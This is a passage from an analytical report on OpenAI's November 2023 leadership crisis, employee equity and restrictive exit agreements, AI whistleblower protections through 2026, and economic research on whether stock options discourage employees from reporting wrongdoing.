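Even a full match would have involved a trade-off for employees. Microsoft stock is much easier to sell than a claim on a start-up's profits, and far less likely to become worthless. But employees would have had to wait for it to vest, and they would have given up units in a company whose valuation had nearly tripled in seven months, growth they could not expect from Microsoft stock. If the price of each unit had risen in line with the company's value, a $2 million grant priced in April would have been worth nearly $6 million at the November valuation.

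So an employee who cared only about money would have threatened to join Microsoft while hoping not to have to go. This is consistent with accounts that the threat was a bluff, but an employee who liked working at OpenAI and disliked large companies could have behaved the same way.

### Why staff signed

The pending sale and the size of the stakes show that employees had a financial motive, but not that anyone acted on it, since both would have been the same if nobody at OpenAI had thought about money. Evidence of what people were thinking is scarcer, and much of it comes from people with a side to defend.

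DailyAI quotes the most direct statement about money, which came from one anonymous employee out of 770. The employee told Business Insider that Altman "is not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Business Insider also reported that a group of long-serving employees, who had built up the most equity, drafted the letter. Their role would be expected if the motive was money, but they had also known Altman the longest and had spent the most years building the company.

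In 2023 OpenAI still had a one-year vesting cliff, so employees in their first year had no vested units to sell. Only 23 people had not signed the letter by Monday night. Unless OpenAI had hired fewer than two dozen people in the previous year, some of the signers had nothing to gain from a December sale. This counts against the sale as a complete explanation, but not against a wider financial motive, because those signers held grants that would become valuable if the company survived.

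Sutskever helped to fire Altman in November 2023 even though he had about $4 billion in vested equity, which suggests that he was the largest individual shareholder. His is the hardest case to explain by equity alone. He had considered the firing for at least a year. When a lawyer asked whether he had worried, on the Saturday after the firing, about losing his equity, he replied, "I was not concerned." His own lawyer then told him not to say what the equity was worth.

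Sutskever can't have been trying to protect his stake when he voted to fire Altman, unless he thought Altman was bad for its value. But he hadn't expected staff to react strongly, so he may not have realised how much he was risking. He changed sides once the risk became obvious. Asked why, he said he had thought that "OpenAI would be destroyed". He was still a shareholder when he testified, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These are reasons to be cautious about his answer, which suits both him and the company.

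Loyalty to Altman certainly moved some people. Brockman and the researchers who resigned on Friday did so before Microsoft had offered anybody a job, which people are unlikely to do just for show. The podcast *Artificial* (2024) recounts that scores of employees posted heart emojis, but these are weaker evidence of loyalty because posting them required no sacrifice. Many also posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which does not mention Altman.

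Signing the letter demanding Altman's return did not prove confidence in him. Sutskever and Murati both signed it, though they had done the most to document the case against him. Before the firing, Sutskever had sent the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. In testimony played at the 2026 trial, Murati said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times been deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

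In the letter, employees complain that the board gave no evidence. This complaint had substance, even though people choose respectable reasons for a public letter. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's supposed lack of candour either, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Quartz reports from a 2024 interview with Toner that the directors had prepared in secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. That explains the secrecy before the firing, but it is a poor explanation for continued secrecy in the days that followed, when Altman already knew and his supporters were telling staff their side. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

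Some employees might not have signed the letter if they had been given a better explanation for the firing. But Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator to look into it, and staff signed without waiting for one.

Best of AI and Wccftech both report that some employees also felt pressure to sign. In *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter*, Toner says that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were "really afraid of what might happen to them". She had just lost a fight with Altman and has an obvious interest in believing that his support was not genuine. But her claim helps explain why so many people signed after the letter already had several hundred names.

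In the earlier petition example, an employee stayed quiet because a small chance of losing her unvested equity outweighed anything her one signature could achieve. In November 2023, the risk may instead have fallen on employees who did not sign, which would have made unvested equity a reason to sign. If Altman returned, each of them would be one of a couple of dozen employees who had not asked for him back, and would be more conspicuous as more colleagues signed.

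Fear that the company would collapse is the best-supported explanation for signing, because Sutskever and Rosie Campbell both gave it as their reason under oath. Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified for Musk. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports her testimony that she signed only because she thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. She expected that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety. She also told the jury that OpenAI had been abandoning its commitment to safety while she worked there.

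Toner thinks this fear rested on a false choice. According to Quartz, she said employees heard that either Altman would come back or OpenAI would be destroyed. If so, the people presenting that choice were helping to make it true, since OpenAI would collapse only if staff left. Senior executives presented the same choice to the board. Sutskever recalled them saying in a meeting that OpenAI's destruction would go against its mission, and Toner replying that it could be consistent with the mission. Her reply may be a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but it would not have reassured an employee who heard about it that her job, research or savings were safe.

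Fear of collapse is hard to separate from money as a motive, because a collapse would have wiped out the equity too. A person with $10 million in OpenAI units could truthfully say she signed to save the company and still have been thinking partly of the $10 million. Comparing employees with large and small stakes could help separate the two motives, but 97% of staff signed, so even a full list of everyone's holdings would leave only 23 non-signers to compare with the rest. Equity was probably one of the reasons many employees signed, but the evidence can't show that the letter would have failed without it.

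### Whether the firing was about safety

The directors' reason for firing Altman matters because, if they did it over his cutting corners on safety, staff helped to remove people who were trying to protect the public. Taylor and Summers, the two new directors, hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the firing, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board had led to the firing, and that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out the pace of development and the company's finances as causes. This contradicted reporting from the time. The South China Morning Post cited people with knowledge of the matter who said that Altman had clashed with directors over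 how fast to develop AI and how to reduce its potential harms.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion in removing Altman, but that his conduct did not oblige them to do so. It criticised them for rushing, giving key stakeholders no warning, and not letting Altman respond. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not anticipated the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop (2024).

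OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how well the summary matches it. Altman had proposed Taylor and Summers, the directors who commissioned the report, while negotiating his own return, and Microsoft's executives had commented on the candidates. McCauley said in her deposition that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, but Sutskever knew of no reason to question either man's independence.

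Safety does come up in the former directors' account. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by "withholding information", misrepresenting what was happening at the company, and in some cases "outright lying to the board", as quoted by Fortune (2024). She also said that he gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, according to Quartz. At the 2026 trial she described a pattern of behaviour concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026).

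McCauley's deposition is more specific. Heath reproduces a passage in which a lawyer put six incidents to her and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision. Three concerned a safety board that was supposed to review models before release:

- Altman said that the safety board had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4, though the lawyer's question did not say whether this was true.
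- He did not tell the directors that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review.
- He claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, did not need the review.

The other three were his slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board, his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release, and a false claim that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Four of the six therefore involve safety. But McCauley was answering yes to a lawyer's questions, and the list doesn't show how much each incident mattered.

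Some of the evidence was also second-hand. The claim about GPT-4 Turbo in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he never checked it with the lawyer concerned. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The trial did not settle who was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

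WilmerHale and the former directors disagree less than they seem to. A director can believe that a model is safe enough and still object to false statements about who has reviewed it. McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Her complaint is about information, nearly all of which part-time directors get from the chief executive. WilmerHale's phrase, a breakdown in trust, accurately describes that problem but omits that some of the broken trust concerned safety reviews. Sutskever went further at the trial, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

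Most of the people who signed the letter knew little or none of this. The directors had told them that Altman was not candid, but hadn't said about what. So the letter is not evidence that 747 people considered the missed safety reviews and decided they were unimportant. Sutskever and Murati, however, knew the allegations and signed anyway.

### What the staff were opposing

The signers objected to particular directors and to how those directors had used their power. They made no demand about external testing, and none of the six incidents involved an outside evaluator.

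The firing also threatened shareholders with a far bigger loss than the 5% assumed earlier for a poor test result. Some investors were ready to mark their holdings down to nothing, though partly as a tactic, so the potential loss was close to 100%. A selfish shareholder would therefore support the firing only if she was almost certain that keeping Altman would ruin the company. Financial self-interest would lead staff with equity to oppose the board, whatever they thought of Altman. The same reasoning doesn't imply that they would oppose a test that might cost them 5%, and an employee who signed the letter could consistently have asked for outside testing the next day.

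OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire the chief executive, and WilmerHale agreed that it had acted within that power, but the decision lasted less than five days. A future board considering the same step will have to ask whether the staff would accept it. Campbell, who had signed the letter that brought in the new directors, testified that she was concerned about them because they did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the departing directors, Piedmont Exedra reports.

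## Exit agreements and the power to withhold equity

An employee who leaves on her own lacks the bargaining power that OpenAI's staff had together in November 2023, and the company may still control what happens to her equity. In May 2024 the news site Vox published documents in which OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and withdrew most of the terms within days.

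### How equity can silence one person

A company's simplest threat is dismissal, which needs no special contract. Employees who leave forfeit their unvested equity, so being fired can cost them a great deal of money. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues probably can't tell who is right. Even if the dismissal was fair, it gives those with a lot of unvested equity a reason to be careful.

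The threat of losing unvested equity ends when an employee leaves. To influence her afterwards, a company needs some power over her vested equity. It can reserve the right to cancel that equity, though this is rare. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

A private company can also let a former employee keep her equity but exclude her from tender offers. Her equity may then be worth millions on paper, but she can't use it to buy a house, and the company can truthfully say it has never taken anyone's equity away.

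### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI wrote its powers over vested equity into the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled employees' units. Altman signed the documents on 10 April 2023. According to Vox, departing employees who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested units. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and it had complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

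A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events. In Vox's first report, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that OpenAI's exit papers also banned departing employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. In return, employees kept the units they had already earned.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that the ban would have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of publicly known facts. A researcher who kept every technical secret could still have broken the agreement by saying that OpenAI's published safety policy was too weak.

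Departing employees also had little time to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, although the underlying terms allowed 60 days. One person asked for another week to review them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". The representative added, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book."

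Vox found that most former employees gave in. One refused to sign and hired a lawyer. In later documents, OpenAI replaced the threat that he would lose his units with a warning that, if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

Altman wrote on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day condition, and all three signatures on the holding company's documents were Altman's. This doesn't prove that Altman knew, since chief executives do sign papers they haven't read closely, but it does show that the threat was official company policy rather than something the personnel department had devised on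 its own.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle very powerful AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put his vested equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues valued that equity at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo wrote online that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with about $350,000 at most.

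He kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets. When someone asked about the sacrifice, he said he didn't know whether it had been worth it.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The promise covered Kokotajlo's units, so he did not have to give them up. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage for the reversal and say that the law offered him little protection.

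Kokotajlo's case shows how badly the incentives worked. He risked nearly all his family's savings with no way of knowing that OpenAI would give way, and when it did, everyone who had signed benefited. Others took such risks too. The law firm Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto says in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that some of its anonymous clients broke their agreements or refused their vested equity so that they could speak. The firm is campaigning for a new whistleblower law, and it doesn't say how many clients did this or how much they gave up.

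### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in May that it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior employees are more likely to negotiate one, so the exception may have covered some of the people who knew most.

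OpenAI promised not to cancel units, but it still controlled who could sell them. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported in June that the company had held three rounds of sales since 2021, and that former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. People who had joined a competitor could not take part in the tender offer and had to sell in separate transactions that OpenAI arranged.

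These limits could keep someone dependent on the company for years. A former employee with $8 million of vested units would have needed four rounds to sell them all, while a current employee could have done it in one. OpenAI told staff it would try to hold a round about once a year, so for about three years after the former employee's first sale, the company could have excluded her from the next round.

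OpenAI had ordinary business reasons for some of this. It said opening sales to everyone at once would delay current employees' sales. It also said the law required it to give all participants in a tender offer the same information, which in the past had included detailed financial data and unannounced deals with Microsoft. A company might well not want to send that to someone working for a rival. But this can't explain why a retired former employee should have a lower limit. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" employees, past and present, had been able to sell at the same price. That didn't answer the complaint about who was eligible and how much they could sell.

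Some former employees also worried about a clause that let OpenAI buy back their units at any time for "fair market value". When they received the units, they had filed a US tax form that gave their fair market value as $0, and they asked OpenAI whether it could now take the units for nothing. A value declared at grant doesn't normally determine the value years later, so the fear may have been exaggerated. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell at $0.

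Two weeks later OpenAI conceded most of these points. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes a document in which the company promised current and former staff the same sales limit, let people at competitors take part, and said it would not enforce the buy-back clause. Current employees kept their priority in oversubscribed sales. The document did not mention "donation rounds", in which OpenAI had let current employees donate vested equity to charity for a tax benefit. OpenAI could exclude former staff from these rounds.

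The next sales suggest that the change was real. Fortune noted that under the looser rules of late 2024, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might be able to sell any OpenAI equity he still held. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reports that in August 2025 current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of shares together.

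### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it. On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, that OpenAI's agreements had impeded such reporting. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint.

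KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements required secrecy about terms that themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

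The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. Equity is not central to any of the four allegations. The agreements would have been just as illegal if OpenAI had offered departing employees a small payment to sign them, though fewer people might have signed.

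OpenAI's decision to rewrite the agreements would not have protected it from a penalty. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to change the wording. The SEC would not tell reporters whether it had received a complaint about OpenAI, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). Vox's documents show that OpenAI imposed harsh terms, but the claim that these terms broke securities law rests on the word of the whistleblowers' lawyers, who were arguing for their clients.

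The complaint also reached Congress. Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and how many employees since the start of 2023 had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. He cited a Washington Post report in which employees said that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. Outsiders need this kind of information to judge whether a lab's own tests are good enough, but under the old terms a former employee could have lost her equity for providing it.

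### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, but the practice it described was much less serious than OpenAI's. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them in June after the revelations about OpenAI, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, but conceded that some agreements had been unclear about this.

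If McCandlish is right about the equity, someone who refused to sign gave up a severance payment but kept everything she had already earned. Losing severance is a much weaker threat than the one Kokotajlo faced, but the payment could still buy the silence of someone who had just lost her job and needed the money.

### How many people stayed silent

Nobody knows how many people kept quiet because of these terms. Most people who left OpenAI signed, but many may have had no criticism to make, or would have stayed quiet anyway to protect friendships and future jobs. The secrecy clause makes counting even harder, since people who obeyed it could not say they had signed.

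Two pieces of evidence suggest that the number is above zero. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, found that broad non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know that. This finding supports the general mechanism but isn't about AI labs. In a public letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

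Some people still worried about their equity after OpenAI apologised. One former employee wrote to the company in late May that he had further questions before he and others could "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity". He wanted to know whether OpenAI would exclude anyone from tender offers. He sent his correspondence to CNBC anyway, but did not let it print his name.

The strongest test would be whether former employees became more critical after OpenAI released them from the exit terms. The June letter came out within two weeks of the release, but some of its signers still worked at OpenAI and had never been under those terms. Confidentiality agreements from the start of employment also stayed in force, so people who remained quiet may have been obeying those. An answer to Grassley's question about requests to contact the authorities would have counted only people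 willing to ask their employer's permission.

The terms may also have affected the events of November 2023. Former employees who had seen Altman mislead colleagues would have risked their equity by publicly supporting the directors. No one has shown that any particular person stayed silent that week for this reason.

### What the law protected at the end of 2026

American law mostly protects workers who report that their employer broke a law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Congress, 2025) would protect workers who report either a violation of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with senators from both parties in May 2025, and it went to committee. In June 2026, he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections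 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

The bill was still not law by the autumn. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that whistleblower protections "deserve Congress's attention" (ARI, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards of any kind had stalled in Congress by the end of that month.

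The bill does not mention equity, but parts of it could help. It protects former employees and forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which could plausibly include shutting someone out of a tender offer. An exit agreement could not waive these rights. Someone who won a retaliation case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) says that she could probably recover vested equity, but that the case law on unvested equity is thin and contested.

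How much an employee could recover depends heavily on whether a court counts stock as pay. An employee with a $300,000 salary and OpenAI's average stock compensation of $1.5 million would lose $1.8 million in a year out of work. If the court doubled only her salary, she would get $600,000, a third of what she had lost. If it doubled the stock too, she would get $3.6 million. She would have to decide whether to speak before knowing which figure applied.

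This bill would have done little for Kokotajlo, even if a court had interpreted it generously. It protects people who go to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager, but he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public. It also does not stop a company from giving a departing employee an unenforceable clause and letting her believe it is binding. Gitau and colleagues, along with other campaigners, have proposed amendments on both points.

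California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, or using contracts to stop them from reporting. But it protects mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a serious danger may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

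The danger must also meet a high threshold, which Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* gives as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. SB 53 doesn't mention equity either. Gitau and colleagues note that a California appeals court recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages, so an employee there could not count on recovering lost options as pay.

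The European Union offers wider protection on paper. Its AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, runs a confidential reporting channel for people inside AI companies. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered reports of breaches of its AI Act. The directive bans every form of retaliation, including financial loss, which should cover cancelled shares even though the directive doesn't name them. As with the American bill, employees cannot sign these rights away. But national courts decide the compensation, and the directive is unlikely to help an engineer in San Francisco much if their equity agreement falls under American law.

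Employees of publicly listed companies, which now include Anthropic as well as Alphabet, have some further rights. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects those who report fraud against shareholders, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added double back pay for people who report securities violations to the SEC. Neither law explicitly covers equity, but Sarbanes-Oxley requires the employer to make the whistleblower "whole", which Gitau and colleagues consider a broader standard than back pay.

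These laws help an employee only if a safety problem is also a securities problem. Saying that a model is dangerous isn't enough to give her a claim, but she might have one if her company told investors that outside testers had found the model safe when they had not. In *Lawson v. FMR*, the Supreme Court extended the Sarbanes-Oxley protections to employees of a listed company's contractors, which could include a testing firm that a lab pays. Many outside evaluators work without a paid contract, so the ruling may not protect them.

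The SEC's rule against silencing whistleblowers most closely fits what OpenAI did, because a company can break it simply by imposing the agreement. It applies to private companies too. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it would not stop a company from cancelling the equity of someone who criticised it in a newspaper.

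The public listing may be the most useful change for a former employee, because the company can no longer stop her from selling her shares once any lock-up ends.

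## What studies of other companies find about employee shares and speaking up

Economists have studied employee equity at ordinary companies for decades, mainly by looking at accounting fraud and hostile takeovers. The study closest to the worry that equity discourages AI lab employees from speaking up found that American companies accused of misreporting gave their staff more stock options than other companies did. Among the accused companies, those with a whistleblower had granted fewer options than those without one. Options may have discouraged whistleblowing, but several other explanations fit the same figures. Experiments also suggest that the effect of equity depends partly on when the holder can sell.

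### Stock options at companies accused of misreporting

A company that overstates its profits usually raises its share price, and the price tends to fall when the overstatement is revealed. An employee who holds options and notices the fraud therefore stands to lose money by reporting it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) looked for signs that companies take advantage of this incentive to stay quiet in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*.

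They collected 784 class action cases, covering 1996 to 2011, in which shareholders accused a company of misreporting. According to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), the cases involved 663 companies and 1,243 years of alleged violations. The control group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation. The researchers then compared how many options each company granted to its rank and file, meaning staff below the senior executives. Posner (2016), writing on a law blog, gives the averages:

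| Companies and period | Options granted to rank and file, as % of all shares |
|---|---|
| Control companies | 1.62 |
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17 |
| Accused companies, from the start of the misreporting to its discovery | 2.49 |
| Accused companies, after the misreporting became public | 1.67 |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, during the violation | 1.37 |
| Accused companies without a whistleblower, during the violation | 2.44 |

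(The 2.49% is higher than both of the last two figures, so it must cover a different set of companies or years. It runs until discovery, which may come after the violation itself has ended.)

While they were misreporting, the accused companies granted 54% more options than the control companies. But nearly two-thirds of that gap existed before the misreporting began, so most of it can't have been payment for silence unless the frauds started earlier than the lawsuits alleged. The accused companies' grants rose only about 15% from their own earlier level.

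The difference between accused companies with and without a whistleblower is more striking. Those without one had granted 78% more options. The gap was about as wide for all the options staff held, including those from earlier years, which equaled 6.14% of the company's shares at companies without a whistleblower and 3.47% at companies with one. The second measure is better for testing the theory, because an employee who reports a fraud may lose money on all the options she holds.

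Spread over a whole workforce, though, the sums look small. At a company worth $1 billion with 5,000 employees, options over 6.14% of the shares would cover about $12,300 of stock per person, and options over 3.47% would cover about $6,900. An employee would gain less than that, because she has to pay the exercise price. A difference of $5,400 in stock, before that cost, seems unlikely to decide whether somebody reports a crime. The people who knew about the fraud may have held far more than the average, but that can't be determined from company-wide totals.

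### Other explanations for the pattern

In a reply that the journal published alongside the study, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for research that could rule out alternative explanations. Posner notes that Call and colleagues had used the word "circumstantial" themselves, because they could not observe why any employee had spoken up or kept quiet. Rajgopal was less cautious in the press release that AthensCEO reprinted, saying the research showed that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make reporting less likely.

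Sloan suggested two other explanations for the large grants. A shortage of cash may lead a company both to pay staff in options instead of higher salaries and to exaggerate its financial results. Or the fraud may lead to the grants, by inflating the share price and so making options a cheap way to pay people. Either would produce large grants during a fraud even if no executive had thought about whistleblowers.

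Some indirect evidence supports the first. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees* (Choi and Gipper, 2019) matched American census data with the SEC's enforcement cases and found that wages at fraudulent companies fell by 9% during and after the fraud, relative to similar companies. A company that was cutting wages might well have offered options instead. The study also found that employees left or lost their jobs at a 12% higher rate, so they had something to lose from the fraud itself as well as from its discovery.

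Optimism might explain why companies with larger grants had fewer whistleblowers, which neither of Sloan's alternatives does. According to research by Bergman and Jenter, companies tend to pay in options when their employees are too optimistic about the company's value. Optimistic employees would accept more options and be slower to suspect fraud, so they might stay quiet because they had noticed nothing. Suspicion could also lead to smaller option grants, since an employee who thinks the accounts are false has little reason to want options and may press for cash.

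The study also includes only misreporting that somebody eventually discovered, or at least alleged. If options are very good at keeping people quiet, the cases where they worked best never reached a court, and the true effect is larger than the published one.

### Legal ways to flatter the accounts

Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western tested both of Sloan's alternatives in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* (2019), using 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016. They studied earnings management, which is broader than fraud and covers any attempt to make a company's results look different from its real performance. Their statistical model compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies could not produce the result.

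Companies managed their earnings more when their staff held more stock options. The increase came from business decisions, such as letting customers pay unusually late or making more goods than the company could sell, rather than from changes in accounting judgements.

Overproduction raises reported profit because it spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units. Suppose a factory costs $1 million a year to run and sells 10,000 units. If it makes 10,000, each unit carries $100 of that cost. If it makes 20,000, each carries $50, so the cost charged against the year's sales falls by $500,000 and reported profit rises by the same amount. The other $500,000 is recorded as part of the value of the unsold goods and will hurt the company later. Ordinary employees are well placed to help with overproduction because they run production and deal with customers.

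Holderness and colleagues found that neither a shortage of cash nor overvalued shares explained the link. Cash shortages did seem to affect how many options companies granted in a given year, but there was very little evidence that overvaluation played a role. These findings make Sloan's alternative explanations less likely for Call and colleagues' results too, but don't rule them out, because Holderness and colleagues did not study whistleblowing. They also couldn't separate what employees did on their own initiative from what executives told them to do, and they note that options may encourage enough extra effort to make up for the damage.

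The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees and weaker at companies with more independent boards. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same researchers, explains that people in a small workforce have less chance to leave the effort to others and can watch each other more closely.

Executives' incentives also seem to matter. In *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022) found that the pay of lower-level accounting staff was more strongly linked to the quality of a company's accounts where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. An employee's shares may therefore do most harm when her boss also stands to gain from misreporting.

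### Experiments on when the holder can sell

In an experiment, the researcher decides who holds which shares, so cause and effect can't run backwards. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared managers paid in restricted stock, which can't be sold immediately, with managers paid in stock they could sell freely. It also varied whether managers could get a large reward for reporting wrongdoing.

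With a large reward for reporting, restricted stock could make managers more likely to report than unrestricted stock did. Without that reward, restricted stock could discourage reporting. The researchers attribute the first result to the fact that people with unrestricted stock can sell before anyone else blows the whistle, which gives them a reason to wait. A manager with restricted stock can't avoid the fall in price that her report would cause, so she needs something to make up for the loss.

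The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. If a report cut the value of a manager's $1 million of restricted stock by 30%, she would lose $300,000, but her reward from a $5 million penalty would more than cover that, at $500,000 or more. Nearly all of Call and colleagues' cases date from before this programme began in August 2011, when most whistleblowers could expect no such reward.

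Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a working paper, tested stock options instead. They recruited 211 people who had received options from an employer, most of them managers or executives. Each read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is disguising expenses as assets, which overstates the company's profits. Options make up about 80% of the department manager's yearly pay. (An OpenAI employee with a $300,000 salary and the company's average stock compensation would get 83% of her pay in equity.)

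The participants then rated how likely they would be to report the superior through an anonymous hotline, from 1 to 7. For some of them, the first quarter of the options vested the next day, and for others in four years. The company's shares stood at $30, and the options allowed the holder to buy at either $20, which made them valuable, or $40, which made them worthless for the time being. The average ratings were:

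| | Option price $20 | Option price $40 |
|---|---|---|
| First options vest the next day | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| First options vest in four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

The group with valuable options about to vest was the most willing to report, the opposite of what we would expect if money at stake kept people quiet. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that these people saw clearly what they could lose if the fraud went on. They also raise a less flattering possibility, that selling their stock freed these people to speak. Of those whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud, and 85% said they realised that this was insider trading. But those who planned to sell were no more likely to report than those who didn't, which counts against this explanation.

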